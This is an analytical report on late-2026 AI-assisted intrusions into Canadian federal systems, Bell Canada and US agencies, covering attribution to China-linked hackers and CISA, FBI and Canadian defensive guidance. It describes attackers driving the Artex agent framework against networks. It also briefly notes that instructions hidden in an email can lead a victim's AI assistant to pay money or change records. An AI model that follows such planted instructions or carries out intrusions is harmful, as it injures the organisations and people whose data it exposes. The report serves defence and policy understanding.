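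Some of the 4,600 are individuals, so the files presumably include personal details such as names and contact information. The government has not published a list of their contents. In Wilson's article, privacy lawyer Brent Arnold warns that a future attack on the tax or immigration authorities could expose social insurance numbers and passport details, but these are not among the reported losses from NEXCOL.

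### The recruitment portal and the precautionary shutdowns

McGuinty confirmed that the attack hit the military's recruitment website. According to Wilson, people still could not use the site to apply on 2 December. The outage came while the armed forces were trying to recruit as many people as possible after years of shortages.

The reports leave some doubt about whether the attackers got inside. Wilson calls the case a breach, and "hit" suggests at least that they reached the site. But a minister could also use "hit" for an attack that staff noticed and stopped by closing the site. The notice on the site said only that staff were working to restore services as quickly as possible.

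If the attackers did get in, they apparently did not take the applicants' data. BNN Bloomberg's *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026), a Canadian Press story, reports the Cyber Centre's assurance that only the export control data was compromised. This matters because a list of people about to become soldiers would interest a foreign intelligence service for decades. However, the Cyber Centre gave this assurance only three days after the first disclosure, while the investigation was still open, and investigators sometimes find further losses later.

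The defence department took down another web page on 25 November, the same day as the NEXCOL discovery and before the public knew of any of this. It told CBC News that it had spotted "suspicious activity" and acted as a precaution. Several departments may have received the same warning that day, although the government has not said so. There is no report that anyone entered the page.

Other federal pages went offline, but the government has not listed them. The chief information officer's statement warned that departments "may temporarily take" public pages and services down while they installed security patches, and Caruso-Moro and Niari reported that some were already down. Carney treated the suspended services as a result of how fast defenders now have to act.

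NEXCOL is therefore the only federal system the government has clearly confirmed the attackers entered. They probably also entered the recruitment portal. The other systems are known only to have been shut down.

### Whether the PHP flaws played a part

A month earlier, in October, Canada had taken some federal websites offline for another reason. Like governments in Europe, it did so while patching two flaws in PHP that researchers had found with AI, as Nichols reported in *Canadian government shuts down some websites amid global cybersecurity scare* (2026). Morrison reported in *Some government websites still down in response to security risk* (2026) that some were still unavailable on 22 October and that 70% of the world's websites use PHP.

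The timing would allow a connection, since "several weeks" before 30 November could mean late October or early November. A department that missed one server in October might have left it open to this sort of attack.

No direct evidence links the October PHP flaws to either breach. Neither official statement mentions PHP, and no press account of the NEXCOL breach connects it with the flaws. It is not publicly known whether NEXCOL or the recruitment portal uses PHP. The government knew about the flaws and was patching its sites from the start, so it is less likely that a major system stayed exposed for a month. The patches that departments were installing in late November could have been for any software.

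Both episodes involved AI and government websites going offline. In October, researchers used AI to help find flaws, and the sites were shut down before any known attack on them. Attackers were already inside the networks in the November episode, apparently with AI tools of their own.

An even earlier alarm, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Statement regarding reported activity targeting Government of Canada websites* (2026), is also a poor candidate. It dates from 29 September, about nine weeks before the November disclosure. Few people would call that "several weeks", and no report connects the statement with NEXCOL.

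### The Bell Canada breach

Bell's breach took place on 17 November. MobileSyrup's *Bell reports some customer information accessed in data breach* (2026) and NetNewsLedger's *Bell says intruder stole business customer data in Nov. 17 cyberattack* (2026) are among the reports that give this as the date of the intrusion, although Xinhua wrote that the company "confirmed" the breach that day. Press reports of Bell's account date from 21 November onwards.

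The most detailed description comes from a small technology site. *Bell Canada Says an 'Agentic' AI Attacker Stole Business Customer Data* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the intruder got into a pre-production environment of Maximo, the platform Bell uses to order and set up circuits for business customers. A pre-production environment is a copy of a system where staff test changes before making them on the real one. These copies are supposed to be harmless, and staff tend to watch them less closely than live systems, but this one evidently held real customer data.

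Faisal cites a notice that Bell sent to business customers. The stolen data included names, job titles, work email addresses, phone numbers and business addresses. It also included the titles of service tickets, which are requests for repairs or changes, and some internet addresses of network equipment. Bell said the data did not include passwords or other login details, highly sensitive personal information or attached files. It also said it had contained the incident immediately and that customers' services kept working.

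Residential customers seem to have lost data as well. *Telecom giant Bell says “agentic threat actor” accessed customer information* (Nichols, 2026) listed customers' names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses and account details. Xinhua mentioned account numbers and both business and residential clients, and MobileSyrup included Virgin Plus, Bell's consumer mobile brand. The simplest explanation is that the notice to business customers covered only their own data, but Bell may have found more victims after sending it, or the intruder may have reached more than one system. When Faisal wrote, Bell had not said how many customers were affected.

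Bell warned organisations to watch for people impersonating someone they trust, NetNewsLedger reports. The ticket titles make that risk greater than a list of contacts alone would. For example, a caller might know that a company's Hamilton office reported a slow connection last month, and ask by name for the employee who reported it. Many employees would believe that the caller worked for Bell, and some would give him a password.

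Bell probably used "agentic threat actor" to mean somebody who used AI agents to attack it, which is how every well-documented case has worked so far. A threat actor is whoever is behind an attack, so the phrase could also mean, taken literally, that an AI chose to attack Bell by itself.

Bell also described the intruder as an "unknown party", according to *Bell investigating agentic cyberattack that exposed customer information last week* (2026), a Canadian Press story published by BNN Bloomberg. This is compatible with calling the attack agentic, because a company can recognise the work of AI agents in its logs without knowing who was running them.

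Bell has published no such logs, so the only public support for the claim is its own statement. Bell is in a good position to know because it can read its own system's records, but like any company that has lost customers' data, it has a reason to mention AI. Bell-owned outlets, including BNN Bloomberg and CTV News, also reported the story, though an independent news agency wrote the BNN Bloomberg article.

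Two things make the claim somewhat easier to accept. Nichols's article lists the federal police and the Cyber Centre among its keywords, which suggests that Bell brought them in, and a company is less likely to invent a detail that the authorities can check. The target, a pre-production environment, is also typical of the neglected systems that the FBI had warned about in connection with Artex, although people have been breaking into such systems by hand for decades.

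The Bell and NEXCOL breaches have no known connection, though the Bell breach and the discovery of the one at NEXCOL were only eight days apart. The government said that "other organizations within Canada" had detected similar incidents but did not name them.

### How good the evidence of AI use is

For the federal networks as a whole, the evidence is an on-record government statement, qualified by the word "appears". The Canadian Press weakened this to "may be" on 30 November, while Wilson's article two days later called the attack "AI-assisted" without qualification. The word "appears" suggests that the government had found real signs of AI but was not ready to call them proof.

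Anand said that officials uncovered the NEXCOL breach after activity that appeared to involve AI was detected. She did not say that AI-enabled tools were used on NEXCOL itself, though most headlines suggest a more direct link. The distinction matters because investigators who search a network for one intruder sometimes find another, who may have been there for months and have worked without AI.

Even so, the same attackers were probably responsible. Caruso-Moro and Niari report that Carney linked the compromised data to the apparently AI-driven activity when he spoke to reporters on 1 December. Ministers have generally talked about a single attack. If officials had found signs of a second, unrelated intruder in NEXCOL, they would have had some reason to correct that impression, but they have not done so.

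| System | Did attackers enter it? | Level of evidence for AI use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXCOL | Yes, according to the foreign minister | On-record government statement | "Appears" describes the wider activity, not this breach specifically |
| Military recruitment portal | Probably; the defence minister said the attack hit it | On-record government statement, by way of the same wider activity | No separate statement about the tools used on the portal |
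| Defence web page taken down on 25 November | Not reported | Timing alone | "Suspicious activity" could be almost anything |
| Other federal pages taken offline | Not reported | None needed, since the shutdowns were precautions | No list of the pages |
| Bell Canada's internal system | Yes, according to Bell | On-record victim statement | No published traces and no named tool |

Canada has not named a tool in the NEXCOL case, although the Cyber Centre had for months been tracking servers that ran Artex and similar frameworks. In Europe, the European Commission confirmed on 19 November that "an AI generated cyber campaign" had forced it to temporarily shut down several applications. Markovic writes that CERT-EU reportedly detected Artex in that campaign, which gives other specialists a specific claim to check.

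Canadian statistics do not help much with any single case. The Cyber Centre responded to 3,216 incidents of all kinds in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up about 26% from 2,561 the year before. The 2025–26 year ended in March, four months before Artex came out. Wilson notes that Canada has no official count of AI-assisted attacks, and cites a 2026 IBM report in which 28% of Canadian organisations that had suffered a breach said it was AI-generated. That figure depends on what the victims believed, and many of them would have had trouble telling whether a breach was AI-generated.

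### What Ottawa has not disclosed

The Canadian government has not named the AI tools or said how it recognised them. ThreatRoundup observed on 1 December that neither official statement explains the claim of AI use. The government might have found traces of a known framework, or it might have inferred AI use from the speed and number of attempts, which would be weaker evidence. The fact that Artex is the best-known framework is not enough reason to assume it was used. The Cyber Centre's figure of under three hours for some intrusions comes from a different campaign and does not describe NEXCOL.

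How the intruders got into NEXCOL is also unknown. They might have exploited a flaw in the website, logged in with an exporter's stolen password or come through another government system. Exporters have NEXCOL accounts, so a stolen password is plausible, but an ordinary exporter's account should not give access to the files of 4,600 people and organisations. If one did, the system did not separate its users properly. An administrator's account would give that access more easily, but the government has not said whether the intruders got one.

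If the intruders used a software flaw, whether it was already known matters to everyone who runs the same software. The chief information officer's statement repeats the Cyber Centre's general view that many of the weaknesses attackers exploit are already well known, but does not apply that view to NEXCOL. Departments were installing patches in late November, so the software's makers knew about those flaws by then. They may not have known when the intruders first got in, which would have made the flaw a zero-day at the time. A known but unpatched flaw would be more embarrassing for the government, and less worrying for other organisations that had kept their systems up to date.

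## Who carried out the intrusions

Nobody has publicly proved who carried out any of these intrusions. IANS's *China-linked hackers likely breached CIA, FBI systems with AI tool* (2026) reports that none of the American agencies had publicly said who was responsible by the evening of 4 December, when the New York Times reported that officials suspected China. Canada had not named a suspect for the NEXCOL breach either.

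The case for Chinese responsibility in the breaches of the spy agencies' open-source system, the FBI's police database and the Agriculture Department rests on four premises:

1. A Chinese engineer made Artex, the tool that officials believe the hackers used.
2. Microsoft reports that hacking groups backed by the Chinese state now use Artex.
3. The targets suit espionage.
4. Officials with access to the investigation think that China-linked hackers were most likely responsible.

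The facts about the tool and the targets do not by themselves establish who carried out the intrusions. The officials' judgement counts for more, but most of the evidence behind it is not public.

### What the tool shows about its user

The engineer's nationality is almost irrelevant to identifying the intruders, because anyone can get a copy of Artex. The Chinese group that Anthropic caught in 2025 used Claude, an American model, and nobody took that as evidence that Americans were responsible for the campaign.

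In the summer, the use of Artex was slightly better evidence of who an intruder was. Its original interface is in Chinese, so most early users could presumably read Chinese. Developers have since translated it, and at least one Chinese company sells access to a version, according to *Microsoft* (Greig, 2026), an article on Microsoft's report of 25 November.

That report is more useful because it covers who uses the tool. Microsoft named six groups. In its naming system, "Typhoon" means a Chinese state group, "Sleet" means a North Korean one, and "Storm" followed by a number means a group the company has not finished identifying.

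| Microsoft's name | Who they are thought to be |
|---|---|
| Salt Typhoon | Chinese state-backed hackers |
| Crystal Typhoon | Chinese state-backed hackers |
| Storm-0940 | Hackers aligned with the Chinese government |
| Onyx Sleet | North Korean state-backed hackers |
| Pearl Sleet | North Korean state-backed hackers |
| Storm-3358 | Criminals after money |

YAC News counts two Chinese groups, two North Korean groups and two criminal gangs. It apparently treats Storm-0940 as criminal, but Microsoft considers that group aligned with the Chinese government, so the correct count is three Chinese groups, two North Korean groups and one criminal gang.

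Salt Typhoon is the best known of the six. U.S. agencies believe it broke into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024, and the hack allegedly gave it access to communications from the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance. No published account links Salt Typhoon to the intrusion into the FBI's database, though readers may infer a link, partly because Microsoft's report appeared hours after the first news of Artex in the spy agencies' system.

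There is also good evidence that Chinese state hackers have used Artex on American targets. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reported that Storm-0940 began breaking into organisations in government, aerospace, defence and other fields in September. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) described a campaign by a group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda. The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries and, according to the headline, compromised 140 targets in 11 days. The organisations targeted included foreign ministries on several continents, American think tanks, and American defence and semiconductor organisations.

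Security companies use their own names for hacking groups, so Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 could be the same group. But 140 successes out of about 200 targets would mean a success rate of about 70%, and Microsoft said most of Storm-0940's attempts failed. Either these are two different groups, or the companies counted differently.

All this shows that Chinese state hackers had the means. It doesn't show that they used them on the CIA. How far the discovery of Artex should move an investigator depends on how much more often China-linked hackers use it than everybody else does:

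odds after finding Artex = odds before × (share of China-linked intrusions that use Artex ÷ share of other intrusions that use it)

Finding Artex is only weak evidence that China-linked hackers were responsible, because criminals and North Koreans have it too. Microsoft's *ARTEX abuse expands as cybercriminals target financial sector* (2026) dates Storm-3358's use of the tool against financial organisations to October, before the American breaches came to light. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that China-linked hackers were responsible. If those hackers use Artex in 30% of their intrusions and everyone else uses it in 20%, finding the tool raises the probability to only 60%. If Artex were a private Chinese tool that turned up in just 1% of other people's intrusions, finding it would raise the probability to about 97%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published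 real ones, but Artex is much closer to the first case.

### Whether the targets point to spies

Espionage explains some of the three targets better than others. A system that helps the CIA analyse public information is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service, and a criminal would have trouble making money from it. The police database would interest both spies and organised criminals. Software that pays farmers seems more likely to attract thieves than spies.

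It is also hard to infer an attacker's intentions from the victims of an automated attack. An operator can give Artex a long list of addresses and break into whichever systems prove vulnerable. The tool typically bombards its targets with attacks on known, unpatched flaws, Constantin reports, so the list of victims partly reflects which organisations were slow to install updates. The Times said it was unclear whether the activity went beyond opportunistic probing, according to IANS. Somebody still had to put American government systems on the list of targets, but that is a much weaker sign of espionage than a patient search for one particular database.

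Spies also usually want to stay hidden, but Artex's users give up stealth for speed. Constantin quotes Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, as saying that these users give up depth as well. An intelligence service would normally value months of undetected access to an American spy agency's system more than a quick look.

Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, partly answered this objection in the Times. He said that China's security services have long target lists, which include well-defended agencies, and are often among the first to try a new tool. A service with hundreds of targets may accept that defenders will catch some of its attempts. It also risks little if they discover it using Artex, which everyone already has. If it lost a secret tool of its own, it would have to build another.

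China's record is a reasonable ground for suspicion. AsiaOne notes that in June CrowdStrike called China-affiliated hackers the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. But that record would make China a suspect in almost any breach of this kind.

### From "do not know" to "most likely"

On 24 November, investigators did not know who had broken into the spy agencies' system, according to the Times article in The Straits Times. Two people familiar with the matter said some initial signs suggested China. Ten days later, officials were "more confident" that China was involved, and they extended that judgement to two more breaches.

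| | 24 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | Culprit unknown; China "may be behind it" | Hackers tied to China "most likely" responsible |
| Breaches covered | The spy agencies' system | The spy agencies' system, the FBI's police database and the Agriculture Department |
| Reasons officials gave | Initial signs, including Artex | Artex, other forensic details and the choice of targets |
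| Evidence from a named outside source | None | SpyCloud's research on a server |

Much of this was not new. Officials cited Artex both times, and in November they already knew which system the hackers had entered. The new evidence about the spy agencies' breach is therefore the "other forensic details", which officials have not made public. With three breaches to compare, investigators might have found the same rented server or stolen password in more than one, or they might have found only more traces of Artex.

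SpyCloud's finding that the server's activity matched the Chinese working day is the only added evidence that outsiders can assess. It is useful but not very specific. Cambodia is one hour behind China, and North Korea is one hour ahead. Microsoft's list includes North Korean groups, and YAC News reports that one of the criminal gangs using Artex is based in Cambodia. Nine to five in Beijing is also eight in the evening to four in the morning in Washington in winter, when attackers anywhere might choose to work to avoid American defenders. AI agents can run all day and night, so a daily pattern indicates only when people were giving instructions or checking results.

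The officials may know far more than they told the Times. U.S. agencies can draw on intercepted messages and other secret sources, and they rarely publish such evidence even when it is conclusive. But the officials spoke anonymously, and an agency may find it less embarrassing to be breached by a foreign intelligence service than by someone using free, downloadable software.

The lack of a formal accusation is only weak evidence that the officials are wrong. Governments often take months to name another state. They also consider the diplomatic consequences, and Trump had just held a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. "We spy on China; they spy on us," he told Fox News shortly before the summit, IANS reports. CISA did not blame any country in its alert on agentic offensive frameworks, published a few days before the Times article.

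Even if the officials are right, "tied to China" could mean that the hackers worked for the Ministry of State Security, which is China's main civilian intelligence service, for the military, or for one of the private contractors that both hire. The officials did not say which. In August, according to YAC News, the U.S. Justice Department said that one such contractor, the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company, had run hacking platforms for the ministry and the military since at least 2018. A contractor may also take on work of its own, so investigators could correctly trace an intrusion to a contractor without learning whether anyone in the government had ordered it.

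On the public evidence, China-linked hackers are the most likely to have breached the spy agencies' system. The system is a likely target for them, officials have twice pointed to them, and Chinese groups are known to have used Artex on similar organisations. The case against them is weaker for the FBI's database and weakest for the Agriculture Department, where a criminal would have had as good a motive as a spy.

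### China's reply

Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese Embassy in Washington, told the Times that Beijing opposes politically motivated disinformation and "the use of cybersecurity issues to smear China". He called for countries to work together on new rules for AI and cybersecurity. IANS reports that the embassy had posted no separate statement on its website by the evening of 4 December. The embassy did not immediately respond to Reuters.

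The quoted remarks are a general denial, with no discussion of any of the three breaches. China routinely denies such allegations and would presumably do so whether or not its hackers were responsible, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

The embassy had used similar language in August, when the U.S. government had overstated its case. The Justice Department corrected its announcement about the Nanjing contractor to make clear that the hackers had targeted the Senate and the Federal Reserve but had not breached them. The department did not withdraw its claim about who the hackers were. Still, the correction is a reason to wait for details before accepting an official account of a Chinese attack, and officials gave very few in December.

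### Why a shared tool hides its user

Investigators have traditionally recognised hacking groups by their habits. A group tends to reuse programs it has written, rent servers from the same companies and try its preferred methods of breaking in first. Its members may type commands in a particular order or misspell the same word for years. None of these habits proves much alone, but a dozen together can link a new intrusion to an old one.

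An intruder's skill also helped investigators narrow down who was responsible. They could rule out most amateurs if the intruder moved through a well-defended network without a mistake, and could probably rule out the better intelligence services if the work was clumsy.

Artex obscures both an intruder's habits and their level of skill. When an AI agent chooses and types the commands, the habits visible in the victim's logs are those of the framework and the model. A spy and a thief who run the same version of Artex with the same model may leave very similar traces. Artex also makes beginners' work look more competent and experts' work look more ordinary.

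Microsoft says the most reliable sign of Artex is a wide variety of requests in a short time, with quick retries when something fails. Everyone who runs Artex produces this pattern, so it is excellent evidence that Artex was used but gives almost no indication of who used it. The internet address an attack comes from might lead to a person, but Artex users can and do change it.

CrowdStrike attributes the attacks on South Korean financial institutions to an "unknown threat actor" in a study that Greig links to. Those attacks caused a national scandal, and the specialists who examined them closely could identify the software but not the people running it.

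A shared tool also makes it easier to frame someone else. An intruder once had to obtain a Chinese group's private programs and learn to use them to imitate that group convincingly. Now the intruder can download Artex, connect it to a Chinese model and work during Beijing office hours. There is no sign that anyone did this in the American breaches, but the evidence officials have described publicly would look much the same if someone had.

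Attribution is still possible when people leave traces as they rent servers, pay for the model or steal a key, write the instructions and decide which files to take. Storm-0940 has been active since 2021, so Microsoft could compare the group's Artex attacks with years of earlier activity, which probably helped it identify who was behind the ConnectWise campaign. Amazon investigators who found an exposed Cairn server could read the operator's prompts, but had only moderate confidence in a link to China. A new group that starts out with Artex will be much harder to identify because investigators will have no earlier activity to compare.

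### No named suspect in Canada

Canada had not publicly blamed any country or group for the NEXCOL breach by early December. Bell had called the intruder in its systems an "unknown party". Bronskill's article on Defence Minister David McGuinty's comments about the federal attack on 2 December is headlined "It is difficult to attribute a motive to the federal cyberattack" (translated from French). If officials had known that a foreign intelligence service was responsible, they would have had a fair idea of the motive, so they either did not know who the intruders were or did not want to say.

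The most obvious reason to suspect a foreign state is that military export files are worth more to a spy agency than to most criminals. The attackers' choice of software is weak evidence in the American cases, and it can't be used as evidence in Canada because the Canadian government has not said which software they used.

Other governments had similar trouble in the same weeks, including Britain and the European Commission. The attacks also extended beyond Western countries. Greig writes that dozens of countries have reported AI-assisted attacks on government systems and banks, and Ghana reported an incident on the same day as Canada. Many unconnected people using the same free tools could explain such widespread attacks at least as well as one country running a campaign against the West.

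The American officials' reported judgement about China covers only the American breaches. No one has publicly linked the intruders in NEXCOL to those in the CIA's or the FBI's systems.

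## How U.S. and Canadian officials responded

Officials could warn people about the hacking tools without knowing who was using them, and Canada did so first. Its Cyber Centre published its main advice on AI agents on 25 October, 19 days before the FBI's warning about Artex and 36 days before CISA's alert.

| Date (2026) | Official step |
|---|---|
| September | The Cyber Centre warns that attackers are using AI to find and attack industrial control systems exposed to the internet |
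| 25 October | The Cyber Centre publishes a bulletin on AI agents, with advice for defenders |
| 13 November | The FBI issues its warning about Artex |
| 21 November | The Cyber Centre reports that servers running Artex are targeting Canadian organisations |
| 30 November | CISA posts its alert, the FBI starts its Countershift campaign, and Canada discloses intrusions into its own networks |
| 5 December | The FBI issues a second, broader notice |

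Some articles date CISA's alert to 1 December, when the agency emailed it to subscribers. The Cyber Centre contributed to the alert. CISA also pointed readers to earlier publications by the FBI, Britain's cybersecurity agency, Google and Microsoft, so much of the content was already public. The main new information was that CISA itself had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools.

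### CISA's ten measures

CISA recommends ten measures for reducing exposure to attack, detecting intruders and preparing to respond. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, summed up the message as the same protections with more urgency. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, emphasised containment, or stopping an intruder from getting any further. Both readings are fair, because most of the measures are familiar but some help much more than others against an attacker whose advantage is speed and scale.

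| CISA's advice | Against many attempts | Against a fast intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Keep systems off the public internet where possible | Strong | Little help once someone is in |
| Install security updates promptly | Strong, except against zero-days | Little help once someone is in |
| Require logins that resist phishing, and retire old login methods | Strong against guessed or stolen passwords | Some help |
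| Give each account only the permissions it needs | Little help | Strong |
| Divide the network into separate parts | Little help | Strong |
| Keep logs on a separate, protected platform | Little help | Needed for detection |
| Watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and odd outgoing traffic | Some help | Strong if someone can act at once |
| Write and rehearse response plans | Little help | Strong |
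| Name people who may carry out approved containment steps | Little help | Strong |
| Practise collecting evidence | None | None during the attack |

The ratings are judgements about how each measure works, and CISA did not publish any of its own.

Taking systems off the internet matters more against AI agents than it did against people. Suppose each of a company's internet-facing systems has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that an intruder can use. A person with time to try only three systems has about a 6% chance of getting in, whether the company has 10 systems online or 40. Agents that try every system have an 18% chance with 10 online and a 55% chance with 40. In this invented example, going from 40 systems to 10 would cut the agents' chance by two-thirds but leave the person's unchanged.

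Installing updates quickly helps in a similar way, because it closes flaws that agents would otherwise find on thousands of machines. CISA tells organisations to start with the most dangerous flaws and refers them to one of its directives, which is binding for federal civilian agencies but only advice for companies and local governments. If an organisation cannot install an update quickly, CISA suggests removing the system or protecting it some other way. European governments and Canada chose removal in October, when they took websites offline because of the PHP flaws.

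A phishing-resistant login requires a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, that a fake website cannot capture and reuse. If the agents guess a password, it is almost useless without that second proof. CISA also wants organisations to retire old login methods, because intruders can often use them to avoid the second proof.

Some attempts will still succeed, so CISA recommends limiting what an intruder can reach. Separating systems in this way contained the breach at the Justice Department's firearms bureau, and would have done so no matter how fast the intruders' tools worked.

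Watching for bursts of activity makes sense while attackers trade stealth for speed, as Zorz put it, but this part of the advice will probably become outdated first, because an operator can already tell the agents to slow down.

The most useful advice about speed is CISA's recommendation that organisations name the people responsible for each system and approve containment steps in advance. For example, if an intruder needs three hours and sets off the first alarm after one, defenders have two hours to respond. If an analyst takes 20 minutes to understand the alarm, 40 minutes to find out who runs the server and an hour to get permission to disconnect it, the intruder will have finished. With the owner and the permission settled beforehand, the analyst could disconnect the server 20 minutes after the alarm.

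Practising evidence collection helps investigators work out after an attack whether an AI tool was involved, though it does not stop an attack in progress. Much of the uncertainty about the autumn's breaches comes from a lack of such evidence.

CISA left backups out of the steps listed in its alert. An organisation without backups may be unable to recover if an intruder deletes or locks its files, though backups can't undo a theft of data. CISA also assumed that organisations have somebody to carry out the steps, which is the main complaint of the specialists who have commented on the alert.

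### The FBI's warnings and the Countershift campaign

The FBI marked its November warning about Artex as free for anyone to share, and local outlets reprinted it. Two versions are now in circulation. According to the FBI's own document, the ConnectWise attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customers' systems. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint from 19 November, describes "attempted sign-ins" to those systems, a much weaker claim because a sign-in can fail. The reprint's wording fits Microsoft's account better. The FBI may have corrected its text, but it is unclear which version came first.

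On 30 November, the FBI, which had already warned about the tools, began offering help against them. *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks* (Caputo, 2026) first reported the campaign, Countershift, which officials called a "whole-of-government effort" to protect critical infrastructure. It covers six areas of weakness and runs until 1 March. *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026) reports that all 55 FBI field offices will take part, joined by experts from CISA and the National Security Agency. The help is open to large companies, family businesses, banks and local police. *FBI’s Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers’ use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) links the campaign directly to the speed of intrusions with Artex.

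Part of the FBI's aim is to get victims to call sooner, as many contact it only after the attack is over. *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the bureau's Brett Leatherman: "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others."

That argument holds even though a single intrusion can take less than three hours, because a campaign against hundreds of targets lasts longer and leaves more time to warn people. CrowdStrike described one campaign with 140 successful break-ins over 11 days. If they were spread evenly, a warning that reached everyone two days after the first break-in would have arrived before about 115 of them. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because the first victim may not notice for a week and some organisations will ignore the warning.

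The FBI published the second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), on 5 December. The bureau again uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The notice treats Artex as one example of a wider shift and in some places goes further than CISA did.

CISA and the FBI differed most on containment. CISA advised organisations to authorise people to act. The FBI wants the first steps, such as cancelling stolen login details and isolating affected systems, to happen automatically, with staff reviewing them afterwards. An automatic response suits a fast attacker better, but it will sometimes react to a false alarm. An office can tolerate losing a file server for an hour, but a hospital may not be able to, so it probably makes sense to automate some steps and leave others to people.

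The FBI's advice also covers accounts that programs use. A program that copies files every night can't press a security key, so it uses a stored credential that may never expire. CISA's login advice therefore does little for these accounts, although it does tell organisations to limit their permissions. The FBI recommends replacing permanent credentials with short-lived ones that work only for a particular task, so a stolen credential may expire before a thief can use it.

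The two agencies also differ on what to fix first. CISA recommends starting with the highest-risk flaws. The FBI says AI agents often combine several minor mistakes to gain administrator powers, so organisations should look for weaknesses that could lead an attacker to something important. A defender who fixes only severe flaws could miss three minor ones that together give an attacker the same access. The FBI suggests finding these paths through automated testing of an organisation's own network, which is what Artex's developer said the tool was for.

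An attacker can hide instructions in an email or an invoice, and a victim's own AI assistant that reads it may follow them. The FBI therefore recommends requiring human approval before any AI system that reads outside material pays money or changes records.

In November, the FBI listed ten sectors that attackers had targeted with Artex, including government. In December, it added law enforcement to the targets of AI-enabled campaigns since October. This could refer to the breach of its own police database, but the campaigns were worldwide and the FBI named no victim. The addition is the closest the bureau has come to saying publicly that attackers used AI against American police systems.

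### Experts on the American warnings

Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, asked five security specialists about the CISA alert and Countershift. Harry Thomas of Frenos welcomed both but said, "I think we're late." If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, he wants the fourth to hear about it while it can still act.

The dates partly support Thomas. CISA issued its alert four months after Artex came out and at least three months after attackers began using it. The Cyber Centre, Google, Microsoft and the FBI had all published warnings by then. But CISA may have warned agencies privately before its public alert, and organisations that had followed its older advice were already better protected. The nearest thing to an official reply is a statement by the FBI's director, Kash Patel, that Countershift should help organisations respond faster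 and make reporting easier. That matches what Thomas wants, but it doesn't explain the delay.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more positive. He compared the government to a weather station, which tells people what is coming and how to protect themselves. He added that some organisations may find the warnings uncomfortable because they may later have to explain what they did about them.

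Warnings are of limited use to small organisations that cannot act on them. Thomas described a worker at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. CISA's advice to plan containment beforehand would help, but only if the utility has someone who knows how to make the plan. Thomas and Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens both want the federal government to help pay for regional response teams and for round-the-clock monitoring that small organisations can share. Countershift brings in the field offices for three months, so it does not provide permanent overnight cover.

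The specialists disagreed about staffing. Strand told organisations to hire now and hoped they would take more people straight from college. Roy Katmor of Orchid Security argued that companies can't counter automated attacks by hiring alone, and wanted public money for automated defences. Katmor has the better case in the short run, because response firms were already turning victims away in October and new graduates need time to learn. But automated defences still need people to set them up and deal with their mistakes.

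Darren Guccione of Keeper Security praised CISA for focusing on basics and warned against treating AI products as the only defense against AI attacks. He also recommended tighter control of accounts and administrator access, which is his company's business. The others also work for security companies, and several of their suggestions would bring customers to firms like theirs. The call for shared monitoring is still persuasive, because it addresses a problem that CISA's list does not.

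### What Trump and Clayton said

The White House showed less urgency in public than federal agencies did. When a Fox News interviewer asked President Trump on 21 November about the breach of the FBI's database, he replied, "I will say that it's not good – I don't like that." According to a Straits Times headline from the same period, he told Americans to "relax".

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, gave television interviews the next day to calm the public after the technology outages. Asked about the FBI breach, he said that such incidents had long been part of American life and that the bureau was dealing with this one "in the ordinary course".

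Clayton was right that breaches are common, and The New York Times made the same point two days later. But the Times also reported heightened concern among current and former intelligence officials because several agencies had found intruders at about the same time. Clayton's answer covered individual breaches but not a run of them, which is out of the ordinary.

Clayton also gave the interviews two days before the public learned that his own office used the breached open-source intelligence system. It is not known whether he had heard about the breach by then. If he had, he may have had good reasons to keep quiet during the investigation, but his reassurance would look less complete than it sounded.

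CISA's and the FBI's later actions don't quite contradict him, since officials often try to avoid public alarm while telling specialists to hurry. But a manager who heard only the interviews would have had little reason to make patching a higher priority, and a week later CISA was urging organisations to act "immediately".

### Changes at the top of U.S. cyber defence

Clayton was answering questions in two roles, because Trump had recently also made him acting cyber director. The cyber director advises the president on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the government. Trump removed the previous director after criticism over the technology outages, according to The Straits Times.

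The dismissal was not punishment for the breaches. Officials said that cyberattacks had not caused the outages, and news of the breaches at the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department was just coming out.

Giving both jobs to one person helps because the director of national intelligence sees secret reporting on foreign hackers and can use it directly in decisions about defence. But each job is large, and an acting director has less reason to start projects that will take years. Clayton also now helps set policy on breaches, including one affecting his own office.

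Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio to lead CISA, which has lost many employees since the start of 2025. A smaller staff can still publish alerts but has more trouble responding to breaches, since specialists may spend days or weeks examining a single victim's machines. CISA would not give Greig a count of breached agencies, so outsiders cannot compare its workload with its staff.

### Canada's advice and notices

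Like CISA's alert, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Agentic artificial intelligence is accelerating cyber attacks* (2026) recommends strong logins, limited permissions, prompt patching and good logs. It also recommends two steps missing from CISA's list, keeping tested backups and reviewing the access organisations have given to other companies' cloud applications. Advice to review that access would have been useful to ConnectWise's customers, whom attackers tried to reach through their supplier.

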